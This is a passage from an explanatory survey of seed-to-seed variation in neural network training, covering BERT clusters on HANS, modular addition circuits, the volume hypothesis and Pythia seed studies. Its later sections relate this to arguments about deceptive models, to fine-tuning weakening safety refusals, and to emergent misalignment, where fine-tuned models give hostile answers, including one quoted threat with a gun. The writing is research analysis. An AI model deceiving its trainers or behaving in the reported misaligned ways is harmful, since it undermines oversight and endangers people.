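The researchers compared the five copies that did best and the five that did worst on the HANS pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer. For each pair of copies, they measured the loss on 512 MNLI examples at every tenth of the way along the straight line between their weights. There was a loss barrier between good and bad copies, but not between two good copies or two bad ones. This was unexpected because fine-tuned image models that start from the same pretrained weights usually have no such barrier. Differences in the order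 of units don't seem to explain it, since the best match the researchers found with the methods from *Git Re-Basin* left every unit where it was.

To compare all 100 copies, they defined the convexity gap, the largest barrier on any part of the line between two models:

$$CG(\theta_1, \theta_2) = \max_{0 \le \gamma, \beta \le 1} B\big(\gamma\theta_1 + (1-\gamma)\theta_2,\; \beta\theta_1 + (1-\beta)\theta_2\big)$$

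The convexity gap can reveal a ridge that doesn't show up in the ordinary barrier. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points on a line is 0.50, 0.30, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.50. The barrier between the ends is zero because no point is above 0.50. But the loss rises from 0.30 to 0.45 between the second and fourth points, so the convexity gap is 0.15. Two runs that kept training from the ends could settle in the two dips, with a ridge between them.

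Juneja and colleagues calculated the gap for every pair of models and used a standard clustering method to group models with small gaps between them, which gave clusters of 88 and 12 models. They did the same with 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned on QQP, a set of question pairs from Quora, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Its counterpart to HANS is PAWS-QQP, in which the questions' words appear in a different order that may change the meaning. The table gives each cluster's average score, with the standard deviation in brackets. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed matches and false ones.

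| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Ordinary MNLI pairs (accuracy) | 84.4% (0.2) | 83.9% (0.2) |
| MNLI | HANS pairs where lexical overlap fails (accuracy) | 30.1% (11.0) | 9.6% (3.3) |
| QQP | Ordinary question pairs (F1) | 0.879 (0.001) | 0.872 (0.002) |
| QQP | PAWS-QQP (F1) | 0.436 (0.005) | 0.424 (0.004) |

The models in the smaller MNLI cluster treat a sentence as a bag of words, so they use the lexical overlap shortcut almost every time. The larger cluster does better on the HANS pairs, but its 30% accuracy is still well below chance. Its models tend to assume instead that a sentence implies any complete phrase inside it, for example concluding from "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" that the senators ran. A model has to recognise where a phrase begins and ends to make this mistake, so Juneja and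 colleagues call the larger cluster syntax-aware and the smaller one syntax-unaware. The models that avoid the phrase shortcut mostly belong to the smaller cluster and do worse on ordinary MNLI, which suggests that they avoid it because they never learned the structure of phrases.

On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, only one of 48 models was an outlier. It scored higher than all the others on sentences from unfamiliar sources.

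#### When a model settles in its cluster

Juneja and colleagues followed the question-pair models through fine-tuning to check whether those in the worse cluster just needed more training. Some shortcut models near the boundary drifted towards the better cluster. Models near the centre of either cluster moved closer to its centre, so further training made their membership more fixed. The researchers suggest that one could therefore predict early in training which shortcut a model will end up with. They did not repeat this test on MNLI, where the difference in behaviour is much larger.

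The training procedure affects which solution a run heads toward early on. When the researchers first trained BERT's new classifier layer with the rest of the network frozen, then fine-tuned everything, the models differed less and no longer formed clear clusters. The loss for the last layer alone has a single valley, so every run begins the second stage from about the same place. RoBERTa, a version of BERT with longer pretraining, also showed no clear clusters and did better on HANS. This partly conflicts with Kwok and colleagues' finding that more pretraining sometimes made fine-tuning less stable. But RoBERTa also differs from BERT in its training objective and settings, so longer pretraining may not explain its results.

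#### Ordinary scores also differ between the clusters

The clusters also differ on ordinary MNLI pairs, where the gap between their averages is 2.5 standard deviations of the larger cluster, compared with 1.9 on the unfamiliar HANS pairs. A sceptic could argue that the models in the smaller cluster fail on HANS because they are slightly worse in general.

Juneja and colleagues reply that cluster membership predicts a model's HANS accuracy better than its MNLI accuracy. All 12 models in the smaller cluster are at least 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's average on HANS, but on MNLI the best of them is only 1.0 below. They add that they used the same MNLI examples both to find the clusters and to score the models, which could exaggerate the link between cluster and MNLI accuracy. The size of the difference matters more to a user than the number of standard deviations, and a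 user could easily overlook half a point on MNLI but not 20 points on HANS.

The result for question pairs is weaker. The clusters differ by seven standard deviations on ordinary question pairs but by only 2.4 on PAWS-QQP, where the gap is about 0.01. The researchers say PAWS-QQP may not capture what separates the two clusters.

The ridge may not cause the difference either. The plain distance between two models' weights also separated the clusters clearly and predicted their behaviour well. Juneja and colleagues consider the possibility that the basins keep models far apart and that this distance determines the shortcut.

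#### Equal loss without equal behaviour

The straight line between a copy that generalises well and one that generalises badly crosses a ridge of high loss, but a curved path can go around it. Juneja and colleagues built such a path using Garipov and colleagues' method. The loss on MNLI, the training task, stayed almost constant along the path, but the loss on HANS peaked between its ends, so many models on the path generalised badly. Juneja and colleagues conclude that SGD finds the better models even though a region of equal loss contains many bad ones.

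The models along a low-loss path perform equally well on the data that defines the loss, but they may behave differently on other data. An honest model and a deceptive one that behave identically in training have the same training loss, so a flat path between them would be no evidence that they are alike.

A low-loss path between two solutions also does not show that SGD travels along it. Researchers construct these paths knowing both ends, whereas SGD uses only the gradient at its current position, and on a flat path that gradient does not push it towards either end. If runs did move freely along such paths, question-pair models from different clusters would have mixed as training continued, but those near the cluster centres instead became more separated.

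Two networks can compute the same function even with a loss barrier between them, so a barrier alone does not show that two runs learned different functions. Barriers are most informative when researchers compare them with the networks' behaviour, as Juneja and colleagues did.

### How networks learn to add

Researchers can also compare two runs by working out how each network calculates its answers. Modular addition, the task in LeDoux's experiment, suits this because a small network can learn it completely and researchers can check every answer. With remainders after division by 59, there are only 3,481 possible questions. Two networks that have learned the task give the same answers, so they can differ only in how they calculate them.

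Networks usually represent each number as a point on a circle, like an hour on a clock face. To add 8 and 7 on a twelve-hour clock, start with the angles of 8 o'clock (240°) and 7 o'clock (210°). They add up to 450°, which is one full turn and another 90°, or 3 o'clock. A network can find the position of the sum from the positions of the two numbers with a rule from trigonometry:

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

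This requires multiplying one number's coordinates by the other's. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this method the Clock and describes a second one, the Pizza, which starts by averaging the two points. The midpoint between 7 and 8 o'clock lies in the direction of half past seven, and the midpoint between 1 and 2 o'clock lies in the direction of half past one. Both pairs add up to 3 on a clock, and both midpoints lie on the same line through its centre. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network can get the answer from the line the midpoint falls on.

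The Pizza method has a weakness that reveals it. If two numbers are opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, their midpoint is the centre of the clock, which lies on every line. Write w for the angle between neighbouring numbers, a and b for the two inputs, and c for a possible answer. The methods then give c these scores:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

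Both scores are highest at the right answer, but the Pizza score shrinks as a and b approach opposite positions. Networks make up for this by using several circles that space the numbers differently, so two numbers opposite each other on one circle are not opposite on another. Researchers can tell which method a network uses by checking whether its confidence depends on a − b.

Zhong and colleagues found that transformers with ordinary attention learned the Clock, while those that always gave both inputs equal attention learned the Pizza. Small changes to the settings or the starting weights could switch a network from one method to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect methods in parallel, and others used more complicated ones. In this task, runs that give the same answer for every possible input can still compute it differently. This difference could matter if training continued,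 as it did for Lu and colleagues' branches.

Which circles a network uses also varies. Numbering the positions in steps of one, two, three and so on gives 29 different circles for 59 numbers, the same as the waves in LeDoux's experiment. A network that uses five of them could end up with any of 118,755 sets. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied modular addition and related tasks, such as combining two ways of shuffling a list. They could describe in advance the whole family of parts from which networks build their solutions, but which parts a particular network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary.

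Different seeds therefore produce selections from the same family of parts, but the selection varies. In modular addition, it varies because the task has a symmetry. Multiplying every number by the same constant and taking remainders turns one circle into another without changing the task. Random starting weights and a random choice of training pairs favour none of the circles, so every circle is equally likely before training starts, and the seed determines which ones the network uses. A fixed prior with many equal options would produce exactly this kind of variation. With LeDoux's sorted data, every seed led to the same selection, which could not have been predicted from a prior without a term for data order.

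Networks that grok, meaning their accuracy jumps late in training, can also encode the same features more or less efficiently than networks that improve steadily. *Same features, different encodings* reports a difference in efficiency of up to tenfold. In one task, sorting snapshots of a simple model of a magnet by phase, the shared feature could be identified as a calculation of the snapshot's energy. The delay before grokking also grew steadily as weight decay got weaker, over a range of more than ten thousand to one, so the timing depends heavily on a setting unrelated to the task.

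Nobody can list the possible solutions of a large language model in this way, so comparisons rely on cruder measures. Brown and colleagues compared the internal signals of Pythia models of different sizes and found that the early layers of models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion weights were very similar. They think this may be because every model must first join pieces of words into useful units. The middle layers of the 2.8-billion-weight model, however, were unlike those of the other large models. That model's design also doesn't follow the pattern of the rest of the family, so we can't tell from this comparison whether another seed would have given the same result.

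## Whether training samples from a fixed prior

Networks that learn modular addition use a few circles out of many equally good ones, and which circles they use varies between runs. Sampling from a fixed prior would produce the same variation, but this is a weak test, because a prior with many equal options predicts only that runs will differ. On most tasks, the prior gives some functions far more probability than others, so it predicts that a few functions will appear in a large share of runs and most will never appear.

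### What random weights compute

Choosing weights at random does not give every function an equal chance. For example, a single unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either −1 or 1, answers yes if b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero and no otherwise. There are 16 ways to assign yes or no to the four possible pairs of inputs. Suppose b, w₁ and w₂ all come from the same bell curve. If |b| > |w₁| + |w₂|, the unit gives the same answer for all four pairs. If |w₁| > |b| + |w₂|, the answer depends only on x₁.

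The chance is 10.8% for each of the six functions that use at most one input and 4.4% for each of the eight that combine both inputs the way "and" or "or" does. It is 0% for the two functions that depend on whether the inputs match, because a single unit can't compute them. A uniform random choice among the 16 functions would give each 6.25%.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, found a much stronger bias of this kind in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. Seven inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers drew random weights up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared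 twice. Instead, the frequencies closely followed a simple law, in which the function ranked r-th by frequency has probability

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln N}, \qquad N = 2^{128}$$

This gives the most common function a probability of about 1.1%. If the law holds down to the rarest function, probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolated, because ten billion draws can't measure a probability far below one in ten billion.

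The common functions were all simple, as judged by a measure borrowed from file compression. This agrees with a general result about maps from random inputs to outputs:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f) + b}$$

K̃(f) is an estimate of the length of f's shortest description, and a and b depend on the map but not on f. The upper limit on a function's probability therefore shrinks exponentially as the function gets more complicated. The formula doesn't prove that a map favours some functions over others, and it sets no lower limit, so a simple function can still be rare.

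By the same law, only about half of random networks would compute one of the 10¹⁹ most common functions, so "random networks are simple" is a little too strong as a summary. The other half would compute one of the remaining functions, which are each extremely unlikely but very numerous. Training data rule out most of these. A function that labels inputs without any pattern has only one chance in 2³², about four billion, of matching 32 yes-or-no training labels.

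Valle Pérez and colleagues also sampled a larger image network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and again found that the more probable labellings were simpler. But Mingard and colleagues cite work by Yang and Salman on networks with other kinds of unit, where the bias toward simpler labellings starts to disappear as layers are added if the random weights are large enough.

None of this involves training, so Valle Pérez and colleagues connected it to trained networks by assuming that SGD samples the weights that fit the training data "close to uniformly". They called the assumption informal.

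### Counting where a million runs end

Mingard and colleagues tested the assumption directly. Their main experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with the task of telling odd digits from even ones. It went as follows:

1. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 digits, stopped after the first pass in which it got them all right, and recorded its answers to 100 other digits. That string of 100 answers counted as the function.
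2. They repeated this a million times with new random starting weights and counted how often each string appeared.
3. They estimated the posterior probability of each string with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that random networks approach as their layers get wider. It can be conditioned on training data by direct calculation, with no training, and they drew a million strings from the result.
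4. They compared the two sets of frequencies, string by string.

There are about 10³⁰ possible strings, so the average posterior probability is about 10⁻³⁰. The same few tens of strings accounted for 90% of the SGD runs and 90% of the posterior draws. For the strings compared, the SGD and posterior frequencies typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior. Strings picked at random would almost never do so well, since only about one in 10²⁵ has three or fewer errors.

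The researchers found similar agreement on other tasks. Adam, in the table, is a widely used variant of SGD.

| Task | Network | Training examples | Test examples | Average test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even digits (MNIST) | Two layers of 1,024 units | 10,000 | 100 | 1.88% (SGD) |
| Two groups of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | Convolutional | 10,000 | 100 | 2.25% (Adam) |
| Positive or negative film reviews (IMDb) | LSTM, which reads text in sequence | 45,000 | 50 | 4.28% (Adam) |
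| Signals from the upper atmosphere (Ionosphere) | Three layers of 256 units | 301 | 50 | 4.59% (Adam) |

In some of these experiments, the researchers could only approximate the posterior for the loss they used. The match was looser there, and they think the approximation is a likely cause.

The posterior also predicted the effect of adding max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest signal in each patch of an image. This change made the best clothing function more probable under both the posterior and training, which is good evidence that much of a network's inductive bias is present before training starts.

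#### What the posterior misses

The posterior does not depend on batch size, learning rate or optimiser, but all three changed the results. With Adam on MNIST, increasing the batch size from 32 to 128 and then 512 raised the average test error from 1.13% to 2.20% and then 2.67%. Quadrupling the learning rate at batch size 512 reduced the error to 2.14%. With a different loss function, larger batches reduced the error instead. Adam and Adagrad found functions with similar frequencies, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably from each other.

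Mingard and colleagues call these second-order effects. That is fair for explaining why networks generalise at all, which was their aim, but less fair for estimating how often training will produce one particular function.

They also tested a theoretical model of gradient descent for infinitely wide networks and infinitely small steps. Even ten million samples from this model missed functions that about a third of the SGD runs learned. They suspect the infinitely small steps caused this, which would mean SGD's step size helps determine which function it learns.

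Mingard and colleagues explain the agreement by comparing the share of random weights that already compute a function with the share of starting weights from which training reaches it. If the first share varies by many orders of magnitude between functions, the second should roughly follow, because training is more likely to reach a function that more weight settings compute. When functions have similar shares, other influences on training can determine which one it finds.

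They tested this by scrambling 20% of the training labels, which made the posterior favour some functions over others much less strongly. The table shows the share of each sample made up of functions that appeared in both samples. The test set had 100 digits with correct labels and 50 with scrambled ones.

| Training labels | Test error: posterior | Test error: training | Posterior draws in shared functions | Training runs in shared functions |
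|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1.61% | 1.88% | 99.96% | 97.70% |
| 20% scrambled | 5.80% | 13.4% | 99.3% | 24.3% |

With scrambled labels, three quarters of the training runs ended in functions that posterior sampling never produced. SGD and the posterior also differed with correct labels, as the last two columns show. Both samples contained a million functions, so if SGD had been sampling from the posterior, about the same share of each would have fallen outside the shared set. The shares were instead 2.30% for SGD and 0.04% for the posterior, a nearly 60-fold difference, and the mismatch was largest among rare functions.

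### Fitting the data without SGD

If the architecture supplies the bias, a network should generalise well even without gradient descent. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a method called guess and check. It draws every weight at random between −1 and 1, checks whether the network labels all the training images correctly, and starts again if it doesn't.

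Each extra training image makes it less likely that randomly drawn weights will fit the whole training set, so the method works only with very small sets. The researchers used a small image network called LeNet, with more than 10,000 weights, and between 2 and 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. LeNet can get every training image right and all 10,000 test images wrong, yet the guessed networks did about as well on the test images as networks trained with SGD. To explain this, Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which is that solutions that generalise well take up far more of weight space than solutions that don't.

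Chiang and colleagues compared guessed and trained networks only within the same range of loss, after rescaling the weights. In slides about the work, they say SGD would do much better without this adjustment, because most of the guessed networks have higher losses.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of the agreement between SGD and guess and check to the starting weights. They produced 2,000 LeNets with each method, all correctly labelling the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, SGD averaged 83.6% on test images and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With the smaller starting weights that engineers normally use, SGD averaged 96.3% and guess and check did no better than before.

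Large starting weights hinder SGD because they make the network's outputs large. Once the network classifies the training data correctly, large outputs make the loss nearly zero, so the gradient almost vanishes and the network hardly changes. Guess and check is unaffected because, in this kind of network, multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number scales the outputs without changing the predicted class.

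Peleg and Hein then started SGD from networks that guess and check had found. These networks already labelled all the training images correctly, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case. SGD is therefore biased towards some of the solutions that fit the data, and these must occupy only a small part of the weight space that guess and check samples. They have a wider margin, meaning that an image has to change more before the network changes its answer.

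They also varied the size of the networks, to separate what SGD contributes from what the architecture contributes:

| Change to the network | Test accuracy with SGD | Test accuracy with guess and check | Source of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider layers | Rises | Stays about the same | SGD |
| More layers | Falls or stays the same | Falls | Architecture |

The result for depth may not extend beyond these tiny training sets, and Peleg and Hein don't claim that deeper networks generalise worse in general. The result for width conflicts with Chiang and colleagues, who found that wider guessed networks did better at the same loss. Peleg and Hein showed that the trend reverses if the loss is rescaled differently, so they rely on plain averages.

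The architecture still contributes a lot to accuracy in these experiments. Randomly guessing weights until the network fits 16 images gives about 83% accuracy on a task where chance is 50%. But using SGD instead lowers the error from about 17% to about 4%.

#### Why the two comparisons disagree

The posterior came close to matching SGD in the million-run experiment but was far from matching it here. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, a 2026 conference paper, points out that experiments for and against the hypothesis used training sets of very different sizes, so it studies sizes in between, using networks whose weights take only two values. Size plausibly matters, since Mingard and colleagues found that SGD and the posterior matched much more closely as they increased the training set from 1,000 digits to 20,000.

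*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) proposes that training on a small dataset doesn't find the better solutions that a large one leads to because worse solutions have more volume in the small dataset's loss landscape. Adding data changes the landscape, including which solutions have the most volume.

A second difference is what counts as fitting. The main experiment by Mingard and colleagues trained networks to output 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and conditioned the Gaussian process on those numbers. Guess and check accepts any network that puts each image on the right side of zero, however narrowly. The stricter condition excludes many of the narrow-margin networks that SGD avoids, which may partly explain why the posterior looked so much like SGD.

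In theory, random weights can generalise well with enough data. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, study a network of width W and depth D whose weights come uniformly at random from all those that fit the training data. They assume that a smaller network, of width w and depth d, could explain the data. A large network can imitate a small one in an enormous number of ways, because its spare units can take many values without affecting the answer, so the imitations outweigh the solutions that generalise badly. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the chance of a wrong prediction on a new input is at most about

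$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n}$$

where n is the number of training examples. If w = 5, d = 2, W = 100 and D = 5, the top line is 5,000, although the large network has 40,000 weights between its hidden layers alone. The bound says nothing when n is smaller than that, so it doesn't apply to 16 images. It also concerns random weights only. SGD could do better than the bound, or reach different solutions that are just as accurate.

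### How far agreement on a log scale goes

A correlation across many orders of magnitude can be very high while every individual prediction is badly off. Suppose the posterior probabilities of some functions range evenly, on a log scale, from one in a million to one in ten, and SGD finds half of them ten times as often as predicted and the other half a tenth as often, regardless of where they are in the range. The correlation between the logarithms of the predicted and observed frequencies is still 0.82. If the probabilities ranged over 30 orders of magnitude, it would be 0.99 with the same errors.

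Mingard and colleagues report agreement typically within a factor of ten, which is impressive when the probabilities span a factor of 10³⁰. But a function with a predicted probability of 1% might still turn up in one run in a thousand or one run in ten. An error that large matters a great deal to an argument about deception that rests on odds of five to one, though it would matter little if the odds were a billion to one.

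The posterior may predict SGD's results less accurately for rarer functions. Mingard and colleagues found that a network's mistakes on different test images are approximately independent, as Jordan found for CIFAR-10. The probability of a string of answers is then roughly the product of 100 probabilities, one per image, so agreement between SGD and the posterior on the strings requires little more than agreement on how hard each image is. If SGD were twice as likely as the posterior to get each of ten hard images wrong, a string with one of those mistakes would be about twice as common as predicted, and a string with all ten about a thousand times as common.

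Researchers cannot measure the probabilities of very rare functions by counting training runs. A function that SGD finds once in ten million runs has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Mingard and colleagues could calculate posterior probabilities for functions with many errors, but they could only conjecture that SGD finds these functions as rarely as the posterior implies. Doubling the number of test images roughly squares the number of runs needed, for example from a million to a trillion.

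An argument about deception concerns a group of functions. Researchers can estimate the group's total probability by counting runs, even if each function in it is rare, but only if the test inputs show which functions belong to the group. In these experiments, the test images came from the same source as the training images, and two networks that gave them the same labels counted as the same function. By that standard, the colour rule and the shape rule from the first section are one function if the test set contains only blue squares and red circles. Many of the differences between the 100 BERT copies would disappear too, since they showed up on sentences unlike the training data. The match between SGD and the posterior is therefore evidence about familiar inputs. It does not show whether SGD follows the prior when choosing between rules that differ only on unfamiliar inputs.

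### The chance of drawing a language model at random

All of these networks are small, and nearly all of the tasks have two possible answers. Peleg and Hein object that the Gaussian process is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Language models also don't fit their training data in the required sense, because no model predicts every next word correctly. One can replace the yes-or-no condition with a graded one, in which the posterior density of a set of weights θ is proportional to

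$$\rho(\theta)\, e^{-L(\theta)}$$

where ρ is the prior density and L is the loss. But nobody can train a language model a million times and count the results.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, use a method that needs only one trained model. They estimate the chance that random starting weights would land in the region around the trained weights where the model behaves almost identically. For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, they put this chance at about one in 10 to the power of 360 million.

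To estimate the volume, Scherlis and Belrose move from the trained weights in random directions and measure how far they can go before the model's behaviour changes noticeably. The volume depends on that distance raised to the power of the number of weights. With 31 million weights, a direction that is 1% longer than another contributes about 10^134,000 times as much volume. A few rare directions therefore make up nearly all of the volume, and a simple random sample misses them. Scherlis and Belrose say that the simple estimate is likely to be too small by millions of orders of magnitude. They improve it by sampling more in directions where the loss is flat, which they can find from information that optimisers such as Adam already store.

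The results fit the volume hypothesis. Networks that overfitted, doing well on training data but badly on new data, sat in smaller regions than networks that generalised well. The region around a language model also shrank during training, as expected if the model was learning a more complicated function. These results show that larger volume goes along with better generalisation, but not that training picks solutions in proportion to their volume.

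Scherlis and Belrose think it is probably false that real training samples from the Bayesian posterior. SGD with added noise would do so in principle, but only after an unrealistically long time. Ordinary SGD has the same problem, and within a single basin it doesn't distribute weights as the posterior does. They find a weaker claim more reasonable, that the chance of training ending in a given low-loss region is proportional to that region's total prior probability. SGD could then still favor some solutions within a region, but one could predict which region a run is likely to reach.

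Even if the weaker claim is true, these estimates are too coarse to settle the argument about deception. Hubinger's manageable case of ten bits and his worrying case of ten thousand bits are about 3,000 orders of magnitude apart, while an error of one part in 100,000 in the exponent for Pythia 31M is 3,600 orders of magnitude. Some of the error might cancel in a comparison of two similar models. But each estimate covers only the region around one set of weights, and the argument depends on the totals across all deceptive functions and across all honest ones.

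## How much language models vary between seeds, including in safety-relevant behaviour

Researchers usually compare only two to ten runs of a language model, and what they can learn also depends on which stage of training they repeat. If they repeat only the fine-tuning, as McCoy and colleagues did with their 100 BERT models, every copy starts from the same weights and shares the chance outcomes of a single pretraining run. Repeating the pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, lets everything vary but takes far more compute.

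### Repeating the pretraining

In 2022, Sellam and colleagues released MultiBERTs, 25 copies of BERT pretrained with different seeds. All 25 are the same size, and only five come with versions saved partway through training. BERT fills in missing words, whereas the models behind today's chatbots continue a text. To study that second kind, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, retrained the Pythia models with new seeds. With the original runs, this gives ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. All 50 runs used the same settings and the same text, about 300 billion tokens. The seed determined the starting weights and how the documents were shuffled before they were packed into training sequences, so no two runs saw quite the same sequences.

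At each model size, the ten runs finished with similar accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests. Van der Wal and colleagues flagged any run more than two standard deviations from the average for its size, using the four tests on which every model beat random guessing. The two flagged runs were seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-weight model. In both, the training loss spiked suddenly and accuracy dropped sharply.

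This rule could miss a larger group of failures, because bad runs increase the standard deviation that the rule uses. If three runs in ten were equally bad and the other seven equally good, the bad ones would be only about 1.5 standard deviations below the average. But a second method picked out the same two runs, seeds 3 and 4. The researchers computed statistics of the weights at each saved step, such as their overall size and spread, and used a standard statistical model to sort the saved versions into five states. The normal runs moved through the states in a single sequence, while seeds 3 and 4 fell back to earlier states. These two runs left the normal sequence long before their accuracy dropped. But a developer could not have used this as an early warning, because the method reliably predicted final accuracy only after about 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

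Runs with similar accuracy often gave different answers to individual questions. The researchers measured this with Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and p_e is the share expected by chance. Agreement (κ) with the seed 0 run peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, perhaps because the models all favoured the same wrong answers at first. It fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. On a test with four options and answers spread evenly among them, a κ of 0.5 means that two models agree on 62.5% of questions. Stronger models would probably agree more often, because these weak models get many questions wrong and each question has several wrong answers but only one right one.

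Scores on gender bias tests also varied a lot between seeds. The researchers attribute this to small, badly made tests rather than to large differences in the models' biases.

### Disagreement word by word

Multiple-choice answers are a coarse measure, because a model can change its probabilities a great deal without changing its top choice. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities themselves. If two models read the same text and give the next word s the probabilities p(s) and q(s), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

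$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{s} p(s) \ln \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

The KL divergence between two models' predictions is zero if they agree exactly, and it grows as they move apart. If only two words are possible, and one model gives each 50% while the other gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51.

Fehlauer and colleagues averaged this over pairs of seeds and over 4,662 positions in text that the Pythia models had not trained on. They used five of the ten seeds at each size. The five include seed 3, so one of the two bad runs probably adds to the disagreement they measured at 410 million weights.

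Disagreement went through four phases:

| Phase | Training steps | Disagreement between seeds | What the models have learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Up to 16 | Hardly changes | Almost nothing; every word is about equally likely |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Falls steeply | How common each word is, whatever comes before it |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Rises steeply | To use the preceding words |
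| Slow reconvergence | 2,000 onwards | Falls slowly in larger models and levels off in the smallest | To pick up patterns within a passage |

In the third phase, the models diverged while all of them got better at predicting text. This is possible because there are many things to learn about context, and different runs can learn them in different orders. If one model first learns how questions end and another first learns which names go together, both will predict text better than before, but their predictions will differ more.

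The fourth phase starts at about the time induction heads form. These are parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it there. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that induction heads may help to stabilise training. The learning rate could also explain the timing, because in these runs it rises until about step 2,000 and then starts to fall, and smaller steps could stop the models from moving apart. The researchers acknowledge that the rising learning rate may have affected the early phases.

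A similar pattern appeared on a test of grammar. MultiBERTs has no saved versions between the start and step 20,000, so only the last two phases were visible there.

#### Common words and rare ones

After diverging, larger models trained from different seeds became similar again faster than smaller ones. The smallest models ended training with about as much disagreement between seeds as they had at the start. One could take this to mean that a large enough model would always end up the same, whatever its seed.

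The results for different kinds of words make that less likely. Disagreement on common words settled early at a low level, but on rare words it rose steeply in the third phase, and the models finished further apart than they had begun. Function words such as "the" and "they" also ended with less disagreement than nouns, verbs and adjectives. The models agreed strongly on words that were very easy to predict, but among other words, difficulty made little difference to how much they disagreed.

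An average over ordinary text consists mostly of common words, so it can improve while rare cases get worse. In an invented example, 95% of words are common and 5% are rare. If disagreement falls from 0.10 to 0.05 on the common words and rises from 0.50 to 0.70 on the rare ones, the average falls from 0.12 to about 0.08. The researchers found changes in the same directions. Their evidence therefore supports the claim that scale reduces variation in common text. No model had more than 410 million weights, so the results don't establish whether a model a thousand times larger would still vary on rare text. All of the text also came from the same source as the training data, and the BERT copies hardly differed on text of that kind.

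### Harmful requests after harmless fine-tuning

Developers care much more about some rare inputs than about rare words. For example, a model should refuse requests for help with something harmful. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new training data are harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much this effect depends on the seed. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general collections of instructions and answers that contained no questions about safety, using five seeds for each combination. After each of five passes through the data, they gave the model 440 unsafe requests. The harmfulness score is the share of these requests that the model fulfilled, as judged by another language model.

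Fine-tuning raised the score substantially in every case, but by varying amounts. The difference between seeds was largest for Llama-3.2-1B after four passes, which scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440.

Some of this difference is noise. The models chose their words partly at random in this test, so the same model would score slightly differently each time. The test also has only 440 requests. If errors on them were independent, scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.02, and five scores would typically span about 0.05 by chance. The gap of 0.09 is nearly twice that, but it is also the widest of the many that the researchers measured. The seed probably has a real effect here, but a smaller one than the two scores suggest.

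Even a modest seed effect can change a researcher's conclusions. For the fine-tuned Llama models, more random word sampling gave a higher average harmfulness score in every comparison, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one model of each kind could have found the opposite. The training data mattered more than the seed. When Fraser and colleagues replaced the written answers in the training data with the model's own answers to the same questions, the scores were much lower.

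### Broad misbehaviour from narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change how a model behaves on other tasks. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. It then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, including some about harming people or taking over the world. They called this emergent misalignment.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested how reliably it appears in 12 open models with between 4 billion and 671 billion weights. For each model they fine-tuned one copy on insecure code and one on secure code, and they used two seeds. They then gave each copy 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and collected three endings for each. One model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while its insecure counterpart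 described threatening the person with a gun. Another language model scored every ending from 0 to 10, where 10 is best. The size of the effect is

$$\Delta = \text{average score after secure code} - \text{average score after insecure code}$$

The comparison with secure code is necessary because any fine-tuning can lower a model's score. Schreiber and Goldstein counted the effect as present if Δ was significantly above zero (p < 0.05). The table shows four of their models.

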